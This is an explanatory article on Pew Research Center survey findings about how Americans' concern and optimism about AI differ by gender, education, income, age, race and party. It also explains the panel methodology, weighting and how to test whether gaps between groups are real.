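# How Americans' views of AI differ by gender, education, income, age, race and party in Pew Research Center surveys

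## How does Pew measure views of AI, and when is a difference between groups real?

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organisation that polls the US public on politics, religion, science and technology and takes no policy positions. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. Since 2021 it has repeatedly asked national samples of US adults how they feel about artificial intelligence, and it publishes many of the answers separately for men and women, for age, income and racial groups, and for the two parties. About half of adults now say that AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. On such questions, some groups differ by only a point or two and others by twenty points. How much a difference means depends on how Pew finds its respondents and how many people each percentage is based on.

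### The American Trends Panel

Pew surveys the public about AI through the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to take its surveys regularly. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, the panel has roughly 10,000 members and nobody can volunteer for it. Pew draws a random sample of home addresses from the Postal Service's list, writes to each household, and asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. The address list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Before 2018, Pew recruited members through random telephone calls.

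Most panelists answer online. Since mid-2024, people joining the panel have been able to choose a telephone interview. Before that, Pew gave members without home internet a tablet and a data plan. In February 2026, 4,930 people answered online and 189 by phone, in English or Spanish, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

Pew gives two response rates for each survey. The first is the share of invited panelists who responded, which was 87% in February 2026 (5,119 of 5,854). The second, the cumulative response rate, also accounts for people who never joined the panel or were no longer active. About 12% of the people Pew originally approached responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those agreed to join, and 40% of the joiners were still active when the February survey began. Multiplying those three shares by the 87% gives a cumulative response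 rate of about 3%.

Results from a survey with a 3% response rate can still be accurate, but they depend heavily on weighting, which counts some answers more and others less so that the sample resembles the population. Pew matches the sample to census figures on age, gender, education and race, including combinations such as education within each racial group. It also matches on region, religion, frequency of internet use, volunteering, party within each age and racial group, and the 2024 presidential vote. The party figures come from a separate reference survey, which people can answer on paper and which has a much higher response rate. *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey*, by SSRS, the firm that runs Pew's surveys, reports a rate of 30% for the latest edition.

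Weighting corrects a sample that has too many or too few people from groups whose share of the population is known. If too many college graduates respond, each graduate counts for less. But weighting cannot correct for differences between graduates who join survey panels and graduates who decline. If people who distrust technology were more likely to refuse surveys at every age, at every education level and in both parties, the panel would understate concern about AI, and weighting on those traits would not reveal it. Weighting on internet use probably reduces this risk, but there is no census of attitudes to AI to check the results against.

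For comparison with the public, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* included 1,013 AI specialists, whom Pew found through the author and speaker lists of 21 conferences. Pew could not weight their answers to match the whole profession because there are no reliable benchmarks for its make-up, so the expert results represent only the people who answered.

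Weighting also reduces precision, so raw sample size is a poor guide to the margin of error. In November 2021 Pew invited every active panelist and got 10,260 responses, with a margin of error of 1.6 points (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology*). The February 2026 survey had the same margin with half as many people. By then Pew was selecting panelists in rough proportion to the population, so the responses needed less weighting.

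### The concern question

The AI question Pew has repeated most often, called the concern question here, asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". Respondents can choose more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew rotates the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from always being listed first. Pew Research Center's June 2026 topline, which lists question wordings and overall results, gives the whole series. The table shows the series alongside the dates and sizes of the main AI surveys. Dashes mark the March 2025 survey, which supplied US data for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, and the February 2026 survey, because neither is part of the series.

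| Survey dates | Adults | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 11,201 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| Mar 24–30, 2025 | 3,605 | – | – | – |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Feb 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 | – | – | – |
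| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 15 points in under five years, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. The national figure has barely moved since, although *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern is still rising among adults under 30. The question asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so the "more concerned" share can grow because people become more worried or because they become less excited. The share who were mainly excited halved over the same period.

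Hearing more about AI does not explain the rise in people's concern. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, concern rose by 16 points, to 47%, among those who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned at both dates, so a shift from "a little" to "a lot" should, if anything, have lowered the national figure.

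A change in the survey can also look like a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2022) shows that the 2021 question opened with a definition of AI and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". By December 2022, Pew had dropped the words "computer programs" and moved the definition to a separate question just before, which asked how much people had heard about AI. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) gives both wordings. Concern changed by one point between the two versions, then rose 14 points while the wording stayed the same.

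Telephone interviewing doesn't explain the change in concern either, because the panel was still wholly online in 2023. In August 2024, only 215 of 5,410 respondents answered by phone. Even if they had been 25 points more concerned than everyone else, the national figure would have shifted by about one point. The effect could be larger in groups with a higher share of phone respondents, perhaps the oldest adults. Trends in awareness and chatbot use need more care, because Pew Research Center dropped the definition of AI from its awareness question in 2026 and also changed its question on chatbot use.

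In its February 2026 survey, Pew asked respondents to predict whether AI's effect over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, both for society and for themselves. Forty percent expected a negative effect on society, and 31% expected one on themselves. Unlike the concern question, these questions offered "not sure" as an answer, which 13% chose for society and 19% for themselves. The 40% who expected a negative effect on society and the 52% who were mainly concerned were answering different questions, so the gap between those figures doesn't measure change from February to June.

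### How Pew draws the groups

"Republicans" and "Democrats" in Pew's tables include independents who lean towards each party. Pew asks people which party they identify with, then asks those who name neither which way they lean. In February 2026, 28% identified as Republicans and another 18% leaned Republican, while 27% identified as Democrats and another 22% leaned Democratic. So leaners made up around two-fifths of the Republican group and slightly more of the Democratic one.

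Income tiers are relative, so a family can change tier without its income changing. Pew adjusts each family's reported income for local prices and household size. It estimates that $40,200 in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, buys what $59,100 buys in San Francisco. Middle-income families have adjusted incomes from two-thirds of the panel's median to double the median, which was about $51,900 to $155,600 for a household of three in the February 2026 survey, in 2024 dollars. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* gives the range for the December 2022 survey as $43,800 to $131,500, in 2021 dollars.

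Hispanic adults may be of any race. White, Black and Asian adults are those who report a single race and are not Hispanic, so non-Hispanic adults who report more than one race are in none of the four groups. The Asian figures represent only English speakers because Pew does not interview in Asian languages. Recent immigrants who speak little English are largely missing from these figures, and their views of AI could differ.

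To get enough Asian respondents in February 2026, Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of the panel, a practice called oversampling, and 554 took part. The larger sample makes the estimate for Asian adults steadier. Pew then weighted the group down to its share of the population so that it wouldn't count for too much in the national total.

### Testing a gap

In February 2026, 43% of White adults and 36% of Hispanic adults expected AI's effect on society to be negative. Whether that 7-point gap is real depends partly on each figure's margin of error, the range that allows for chance in who was sampled. At 95% confidence, about 95 of every 100 samples drawn the same way would produce a range containing the true figure. The margin is 1.9 points for the 3,117 White respondents and 4.4 points for the 683 Hispanic respondents.

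Simply adding the two margins would exaggerate the uncertainty, because it supposes that both samples missed by the full amount in opposite directions. Chance errors in separate groups are independent and partly cancel, so the squares add instead:

√(1.9² + 4.4²) = √(3.61 + 19.36) ≈ 4.8 points

The 7-point gap is larger than the combined margin of 4.8 points, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. Hispanic and Black adults, at 36% and 35%, differ by only 1 point. Their margins of 4.4 and 4.9 points combine to about 6.6, so chance could easily explain that difference. This does not establish that the two groups agree, because a true difference of five points in either direction would fit the same data.

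The same calculation gives rough thresholds for other comparisons in the February survey. The gap needs to be a little over 3 points between men and women or between Republicans and Democrats, about 5 points between adults under 30 and any older group, and 6 to 7.5 points between Asian adults and any other racial or ethnic group. The June survey was smaller, and the margins in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) give a threshold of nearly 4 points for gender and party. These thresholds are higher than necessary for rare answers, because Pew's published margins assume that about 50% of respondents give an answer. When 10% do, the margin is about three-fifths as wide.

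A single statistically significant gap is weaker evidence than it seems when there are many comparisons. Pew's February table on AI and society splits adults by gender, race, age, income, party and how much they have heard about AI. That makes 20 pairs of groups, each with four possible answers, or 80 comparisons. If no two groups truly differed, about four of the 80 gaps would still be significant at the 95% level by chance. A gap that is barely significant in one survey therefore deserves little weight until it appears in another survey. A gap that recurs across questions and years is much harder to attribute to chance.

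Even a real difference between groups can be misread. Hispanic adults were less likely than White adults to expect bad effects from AI, but they were only 3 points more likely to expect good ones. They were 6 points more likely to say they were not sure, and about equally likely to expect mixed effects. Most of the gap in pessimism therefore reflects greater uncertainty among Hispanic adults, not greater optimism about AI.

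Comparing two groups does not show what caused the difference between them, because groups that differ in one trait differ in others as well. Hispanic adults are younger on average than White adults, and in this survey the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, so a comparison of people of the same age might well show a wider gap. The raw gap is the difference between the published percentages. An adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that compares people who are alike on other measured traits. The raw gap is the right figure for describing what each group thinks, but an adjusted gap is needed to examine whether ethnicity has any connection with the answer beyond age or income.

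Pew seldom reports adjusted differences in its AI work. The exception in the February 2026 survey concerns Asian adults, who use chatbots more and are often more hopeful about AI. Gottfried and colleagues state in a footnote that this pattern persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education, so higher incomes or more schooling are unlikely to explain all of it. The footnote does not mention occupation or time spent in the United States, and either could still explain the pattern. It also does not give the size of the adjusted gap.

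## Are women more worried about AI than men?

Women have been warier of AI than men in Pew's surveys since 2021, mostly by 6 to 13 points on questions about AI in general. Men and women differ more in optimism than in worry. They share many worries, but men are much more likely to expect AI to do some good for them or for society.

### The gap from 2021 to 2026

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, some of the widest differences between men and women concerned driverless cars. According to Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* (2022), 37% of men and 17% of women thought widespread use of these cars would be good for society. Doubts about safety may explain part of this gap, since 49% of men but 30% of women expected driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries on the roads. In addition, 54% of women and 35% of men said they would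 be uncomfortable sharing the road with them.

Men and women were closer in their views of technology in general. Most men (54%) said it had affected society mostly for the better, compared with 42% of women. Another 45% of women and 37% of men said its effects were equally good and bad, so few people of either sex thought it had done mostly harm. Women were also more often undecided. Some 46% of women weren't sure whether AI could ever make consistently fair decisions in complex situations, compared with 35% of men.

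In August 2024, 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Only 7% of women and 15% of men were more excited than concerned, down from 13% and 22% in 2021, so the gender gap in excitement hardly changed. McClain and Park break down the June 2026 responses on concern by age but not by gender, so it is unclear whether the 9-point gap in concern has changed since 2024.

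The February 2026 survey covered similar ground with its two questions about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives the full results:

| Expected impact of AI | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Equally both (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On them personally: men | 29 | 27 | 27 | 16 |
| On them personally: women | 17 | 33 | 27 | 22 |
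| On society: men | 22 | 36 | 30 | 12 |
| On society: women | 11 | 43 | 31 | 15 |

Women were 12 points less likely than men to expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, 6 points more likely to expect a negative one, and 6 points more likely to say they weren't sure. Men were about evenly split between expecting a positive and a negative effect on their own lives, while among women pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly two to one. Women were also 11 points less likely than men to expect a positive effect on society and 7 points more likely to expect a negative one. Except for the smaller differences in the last two columns of the society question, all of these gaps are clearly larger than the roughly 3 points that chance could produce.

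Most women (68%) and most men (58%) said AI is advancing too quickly. Men were more likely than women to say the pace is about right (23% vs. 14%), and almost nobody said it is too slow.

### Specific worries

The gap nearly disappears when Pew asks about specific harms. In August 2024 it asked how concerned people were about harms such as job losses, inaccurate information, bias and the misuse of personal data. McClain and colleagues describe most of the differences between men and women in the general public as minimal. The loss of human connection was an exception, with 63% of women and 52% of men extremely or very concerned about it.

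Women are more concerned than men about AI overall, but not about most of its specific harms. One likely reason is that people answering the overall question had to weigh worry against excitement. Someone who fears job losses but expects to gain from AI could reasonably answer "equally both", while someone with the same fear who expects no gain would probably answer "more concerned". In the same survey, 31% of men and 18% of women thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them. The February 2026 results also fit this explanation, with 35% of men and 25% of women saying chatbots helped their productivity.

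*Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the UMBC Institute of Politics, found a larger gender gap on a specific harm than Pew did. In Maryland, 67% of women and 50% of men were "very" concerned about AI and automation replacing human jobs. The poll covered only one state and came about a year after Pew's. It also counted only people who answered "very", whereas Pew combined "extremely" and "very", so a difference in how strongly men and women worry could show up in one poll and not the other. Pew's small gaps in 2024 are therefore good evidence that men share these worries, but weaker evidence that they feel them as intensely.

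### Do women use AI less, or know less about it?

Lack of experience with AI probably doesn't explain why women are warier of it than men. In August 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they used one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If inexperience were the reason, the gap in attitudes should have shrunk as more women began using AI, but women were still much less hopeful about it.

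Pew Research Center describes the gender gap in chatbot use as closed, but it has changed the question since 2024. That year it asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, a group Gottfried and colleagues put at about seven in ten adults. Some of the remaining roughly three in ten may have used an AI assistant without knowing the word "chatbot". If more of those uncounted users were women than men, the 2024 survey overstated the gap.

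This is unlikely to explain the whole change. The gap shrank by 8 points, from 11 to 3. If 30 of every 100 women were not asked, explaining all 8 points would require more than a quarter of those unasked women to have been chatbot users, and none of the unasked men. The new wording also adds some doubt, because a person who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to having "ever used" a chatbot but no to using one now. Women probably did catch up, but the 11-point and 3-point gaps are not directly comparable.

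Men are still more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and to be extremely or very confident in using them (22% against 15%). Equal shares of men and women (44%) use ChatGPT, but more men use Gemini (29% against 20%) and Copilot (22% against 13%), which suggests that more men use several chatbots.

Men are also more likely than women to say they have heard or read a lot about AI (55% versus 41% in February 2026). This probably explains only a little of the gap in concern. In Pew's 2023 survey, concern was 11 points lower among people who had heard a lot about AI than among those who had heard a little. If that difference were the same for men and women, a 14-point difference in awareness would produce a gap in concern of about 1.5 points (0.14 × 11), compared with the 9-point gap Pew found in 2024. The calculation mixes three surveys, but even doubling the result would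 leave most of the gap unexplained.

Frequency of use is harder to rule out. Daily users may grow more comfortable with AI, but people who expect little from it also have less reason to use it every day. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, looked for signs that people's views of AI affect how often they use it, using the 2023 and 2024 waves of a British government survey, with 9,172 adults. Overall, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was 16.8 percentage points among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health and 4.7 points among those optimistic about its effect on society.

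They also built separate statistical models for men and women to predict who used AI weekly from traits such as education, occupation, self-rated understanding of AI and worry about its social risks. Among adults aged 18 to 35, worry was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth most useful for men. But the models were not very accurate. Given one weekly user and one other person, they rated the weekly user as more likely to use AI weekly 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

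Stephany and Duszynski matched people from the 2023 survey with similar people from 2024 who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society. Among young women, 34% of the more optimistic group used AI, compared with 14% of the other group. Among young men, the figures were 38% and 22%. Only the difference among women was statistically significant, but the gaps of 20 and 16 points are too close to establish that optimism matters more for women. The two surveys had different respondents, and Stephany and Duszynski do not claim to have found a cause. Their results make it plausible that worry keeps some women from using AI, but it is also possible that using AI reduces worry.

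### AI experts and teenagers

The gap between men and women also appears among AI experts, who know far more about the technology than the public. In Pew's 2024 survey of experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned, while 11% of men and 24% of women were more concerned than excited. Men were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (81% against 64%). These percentages describe only the conference authors and speakers who took part, not the whole profession.

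Among both experts and the public, women were roughly half as likely as men to be mainly excited about AI. The gap in percentage points was larger among experts (23 points, compared with 8 among the public), but only 15% of men in the public were mainly excited, so women there could not have trailed them by more than 15 points. Female experts were more excited than other women and twice as likely to be mainly excited as men in the general public, but they were still less excited than male experts.

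Female experts were also far more worried than male experts about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, while men and women in the public barely differed on these harms. Half of male experts but only 27% of female experts thought the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well. Some of these gaps could reflect where the experts work. University experts were much less confident than those at companies that firms would develop AI responsibly, and the women may have been more likely than the men to work at universities.

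The gap also appears among teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, published in February 2026, covers 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 surveyed in September and October 2025. Boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates and for similar tasks. But 41% of boys and 30% of girls expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, and 35% of boys and 27% of girls expected a positive effect on society. If boys and girls each made up about half the sample, chance could account for a gap of up to 6 or 7 points, so the 11-point gap is clear, while the 8-point gap only narrowly exceeds that range.

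Boys were also more likely than girls to think AI would do better than people at driving (27% against 19%), customer service and teaching a skill. Boys and girls did not differ on medical diagnosis, writing songs or hiring decisions.

### Risk and jobs as explanations

Pew's tables do not establish why women are warier, since men and women also differ in other ways, such as their jobs. Pew reported that gender still made a difference to views in 2021 after accounting for traits such as party, education and race, so those traits are unlikely to be the full explanation. It did not mention accounting for occupation or willingness to take risks.

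Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tested both in *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*, in *PNAS Nexus*. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians through the polling firm YouGov's opt-in panel (Hedrih, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, 2026). Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, a modest difference of about half a point (The Brighter Side of News, *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*). *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that women were "about 11% more likely" to think the risks greater, but the 11% is how much higher women's average score was.

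To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked people to choose between a hypothetical $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain money indicates a dislike of risk. More women than men chose it. Men and women who preferred the gamble rated AI about equally risky. A clear gender gap appeared only among people who took the certain money.

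The researchers then ran an experiment in which each respondent read about a company considering generative AI. Respondents were told the chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, which varied from 30% to 100%. When net job gains were certain, men and women supported the company's plan about equally. At a 30% chance, average support was 2.98 out of 5 among men and 2.63 among women.

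Because the researchers varied the odds, the experiment is good evidence that poor job prospects reduce women's support for AI more than men's. It is weaker evidence for Magistro's interpretation, quoted by Northeastern Global News, that the gap is "about aversion to uncertainty". A 30% chance of job gains is less certain than a guarantee, but it is also worse on average. Women might dislike the uncertainty more than men do, or they might care more about the jobs at stake. To tell which, a study would need to compare scenarios with the same average outcome but different amounts of risk.

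When the study's researchers asked people to describe AI's benefits in their own words, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were. Pew's February 2026 results are similar, with 22% of women and 16% of men unsure how AI would affect them.

Occupation could matter because women hold many of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI may replace. Borwein and colleagues found that, among people without a university degree, women's jobs were more exposed to automation than men's. Smith (2026) reports in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment has recently grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI. Women may therefore have good reason to expect less from AI at work. But women rated AI as riskier than men did even at the same level of education, and teenage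 girls are less hopeful than boys even though most of them don't have jobs yet.

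## What difference do education, income, age and race make?

Education makes more difference to how much Americans have heard about AI than to how worried they are about it. In June 2025, 60% of adults with a postgraduate degree had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 38% of adults with a high school education or less (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The gap in concern between the two groups was half as large. The table shows these results alongside scores from a knowledge test that Pew ran in December 2022. All the other columns are from June 2025.

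| Education | All six test answers right (%) | Heard a lot about AI (%) | Interact with AI several times a day or more (%) | More concerned than excited (%) | Rate benefits to society high (%) | Rate risks to society high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 53 | 60 | 46 | 43 | 33 | 61 |
| College degree | 46 | 55 | 39 | 46 | 32 | 62 |
| Some college | 28 | 47 | 30 | 53 | 23 | 60 |
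| High school or less | 14 | 38 | 20 | 54 | 20 | 51 |

### What people have heard and what they know

The figures on awareness and interaction are people's own estimates. Someone whose email program filters spam uses AI every day, perhaps without knowing it. Pew Research Center's 2022 test checked whether people could recognise AI in everyday products. It had six multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer, three wrong ones and a "not sure" option. One question offered a fitness tracker, a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter, and 68% correctly chose the tracker. The question about spam filters had the lowest share of correct answers, at 51%.

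Overall, 30% of adults got all six questions right, and 31% got two or fewer right. Among adults with a high school education or less, 51% got two or fewer right.

The gap between the most and least educated groups was 39 points on the 2022 test, compared with 22 points on self-reported awareness in 2025. Some of the difference may reflect the two and a half years between the surveys. But self-reported awareness matched knowledge only loosely even in 2022, when just 47% of people who said they had heard a lot about AI answered every question correctly. The test is also dated, because a person can know chatbots well without knowing how a spam filter works, and chatbots were the first kind of AI that came to mind for 29% of adults in February 2026.

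The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in June 2025, and was 48% in February 2026. Awareness may have levelled off, but Pew also changed the question. Through 2025, it opened by explaining that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as examples. Gottfried and colleagues dropped that explanation in 2026. People may now think mainly of chatbots when they answer, and it is unclear whether that raises or lowers the share who say they have heard a lot.

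### Why graduates see more risk but feel less concern

Postgraduates were more likely than adults with a high school education or less to rate AI's risks to society as high, but less likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Most of the difference in risk ratings comes from the share who were not sure how large the risks were, which was 17% of the less educated group and 5% of postgraduates. Among people who gave a rating, 61% of the less educated group and 64% of postgraduates rated the risks as high.

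The same calculation leaves a clear gap on benefits, which 26% of the less educated group and 35% of postgraduates rated as high. More educated people therefore seem to see about as much risk as others but more benefit. This would lower their overall concern, as it seems to for men.

In 2023, Pew Research Center had already found that Americans with more education tended to be more positive about AI's impact in many areas. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that less educated people were also more concerned about AI in Pew's survey of 25 countries.

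Support for particular uses of AI varies even more with education. In June 2025, 85% of postgraduates and 52% of adults with a high school education or less thought AI should play some role in developing new medicines. In the less educated group, 36% would not let AI help with their daily tasks at all, compared with 14% of postgraduates. But postgraduates were also more likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (69% against 51%).

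### Income

The demographic tables in the February 2026 report show income but not education. Income is only a rough substitute for education, since many teachers have postgraduate degrees but middling incomes. The table leaves out people who expected equally positive and negative effects.

| Answer in February 2026 (%) | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a lot about AI | 44 | 47 | 60 |
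| Use chatbots | 41 | 49 | 66 |
| Positive effect on them personally | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| Negative effect on them personally | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Not sure of effect on them | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Positive effect on society | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| Negative effect on society | 40 | 42 | 33 |
| Not sure of effect on society | 19 | 11 | 8 |

Upper-income adults were the only income group in which more people expected AI to help them than to harm them, though more of them were pessimistic than optimistic about its effect on society. Lower- and middle-income adults were equally likely to expect AI to harm them personally and differed mainly in how many were unsure.

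Among people who gave an opinion, 44% of lower-income adults and 27% of upper-income adults expected AI to have a negative effect on their own lives. Uncertainty therefore doesn't explain this income gap, although it largely explained the education gap in views of AI's risks.

Views differ more by income on healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the June 2026 survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected the use of AI for things like diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026) gives newer figures on education from the same survey: 41% of postgraduates, 34% of other college graduates and 30% of all adults would be comfortable with their own doctor using AI in this way.

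### Does awareness bring approval?

In February 2026, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect it to have a positive effect on society (20% against 13%), but about as likely to expect a negative one (39% against 41%). They were half as likely to be unsure (8% against 16%).

People's answers about their own lives followed the same pattern. Among those who had heard a lot about AI, 29% expected it to help them, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little, while 31% of each group expected it to harm them. About half of the people who had heard nothing were unsure on both questions, but that group had only 127 respondents.

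These figures compare different people at one moment, and people who already like AI may read more about it. The figures therefore don't show that unsure people become optimists as they learn about AI, and the trend over time counts against that conclusion. Between December 2022 and June 2025, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 21 points, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

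People who know more about AI or use it more often are also less likely to be mainly concerned about it. Among people who got full marks on the 2022 test, 31% were mainly concerned and 21% mainly excited, compared with 42% and 12% of those with two or fewer right answers. In June 2025, 42% of people who interacted with AI several times a day or more were mainly concerned and only 16% were mainly excited. Among those who interacted with it less than several times a week, 62% were mainly concerned.

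### Young adults

Young adults most clearly combine high awareness of AI with pessimism about it. In February 2026, 61% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI and 66% used chatbots, the highest shares of any age group. They were also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48%) and on themselves (37%).

In 2021, concern about AI rose steadily with age. The table, from McClain and Park, shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

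| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Every age group became much more concerned between 2022 and 2023. Since then the national figure has barely changed, but only because rising concern in some groups has offset falling concern in others. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group has continued through three surveys in a row and is nearly as large as the rise among young adults, which McClain and Park focus on.

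The margin of error for adults under 30 was probably about 5 points in the June 2026 survey, so their 16-point rise since 2024 is very unlikely to be due to chance, though their 4-point gap below the oldest group could be. Young adults' excitement also fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

New members of the age group cannot explain the rise since 2024 either. Fewer than one in six adults under 30 in June 2026 had been too young to take the August 2024 survey. If all of them were mainly concerned and nobody else had changed their mind, concern would have reached just under 50%, not 55%, so many young adults must have become more worried.

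Jobs are probably part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Those 20 years cover much more of a young adult's working life than of a 60-year-old's. But expecting fewer jobs in the country does not reliably make people more concerned about AI overall. Adults aged 30 to 49 are about as likely as those under 30 to expect job losses (74%, up from 66%), yet their concern rose by only 4 points over the same period. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share expecting job losses rose from 69% to 72%, while concern fell by 9 points.

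Young adults are also more likely than older adults to think AI will weaken people's abilities. In June 2025, 61% of those under 30 thought it would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Similarly, 58% of the younger group and 40% of the older group thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In February 2026, 25% of young adults said chatbots helped their own creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, while older groups were more clearly positive.

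Young adults' pessimism about AI now extends to medicine. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in June 2026, according to Yam and colleagues. Among adults aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42%. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the national result again barely changed, with 37% expecting better health and 36% expecting worse. Fear of losing a job would not by itself lead anyone to expect worse medical care, so young adults seem to have become more negative about AI in general.

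### Asian, Black, Hispanic and White adults

Asian adults are the only one of the four racial and ethnic groups in which more people expect AI to help them than to harm them. The table gives the February 2026 results.

| Group | Positive effect on them (%) | Equally both (%) | Negative effect on them (%) | Not sure (%) | Use chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 41 | 29 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
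| Black | 20 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Hispanic | 23 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 49 |
| White | 21 | 27 | 33 | 18 | 46 |

Asian adults' more favourable views persist after Pew accounts for gender, age, income and education. The income figures are consistent with this, since even upper-income adults as a whole were less hopeful than Asian adults about AI's effect on their own lives (34% positive). About half of Asian adults use chatbots daily, compared with a quarter or fewer in each of the other racial and ethnic groups.

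Among Asian adults, 30% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 24% a negative one, a difference that chance could explain. About six in ten thought AI was advancing too quickly. But they were again the most open group on healthcare, with 65% willing to let AI play some role in decisions on insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults.

White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to expect AI to harm them. In the June 2025 survey, 63% of White adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 47% of Hispanic, 45% of Black and 40% of Asian adults. White adults were also more likely to have little or no concern about people missing out by being too reluctant to use AI (47%, compared with 26% to 30% of the other groups).

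Since 2022, the share who expect AI in medicine to worsen patients' health has risen by 11 to 12 points among both Black and Hispanic adults.

How awareness of AI differs by race depends heavily on the measure. In the 2022 test, 34% of White adults and 14% of Black adults got all six answers right. But in June 2025, Black adults were at least as likely as White adults to say they had heard a lot about AI (49% and 45%). Black adults may have caught up, or the two groups may differ in what they count as "a lot".

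### Models that include several traits

The education and income gaps are hard to interpret separately because people with more education tend to earn more. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses data from Pew's August 2024 survey to estimate how each of several traits relates to a person's expectations of AI, after accounting for the others. Expectations are rated on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative. The model includes age, gender, race, education, income, region, political ideology, whether the person lives in a metropolitan area and whether they use generative AI.

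Women still had more negative expectations than men, with a coefficient of 0.472. If a man has a 50% chance of answering on the negative side of some point on the scale, then under the model, an otherwise similar woman would have a chance of about 62%. Hispanic adults and people who used generative AI were more positive, with coefficients of −0.646 and −0.539, which would lower the same 50% chance to about 34% and 37%. So differences in age, income or education do not fully explain why Hispanic adults are less pessimistic.

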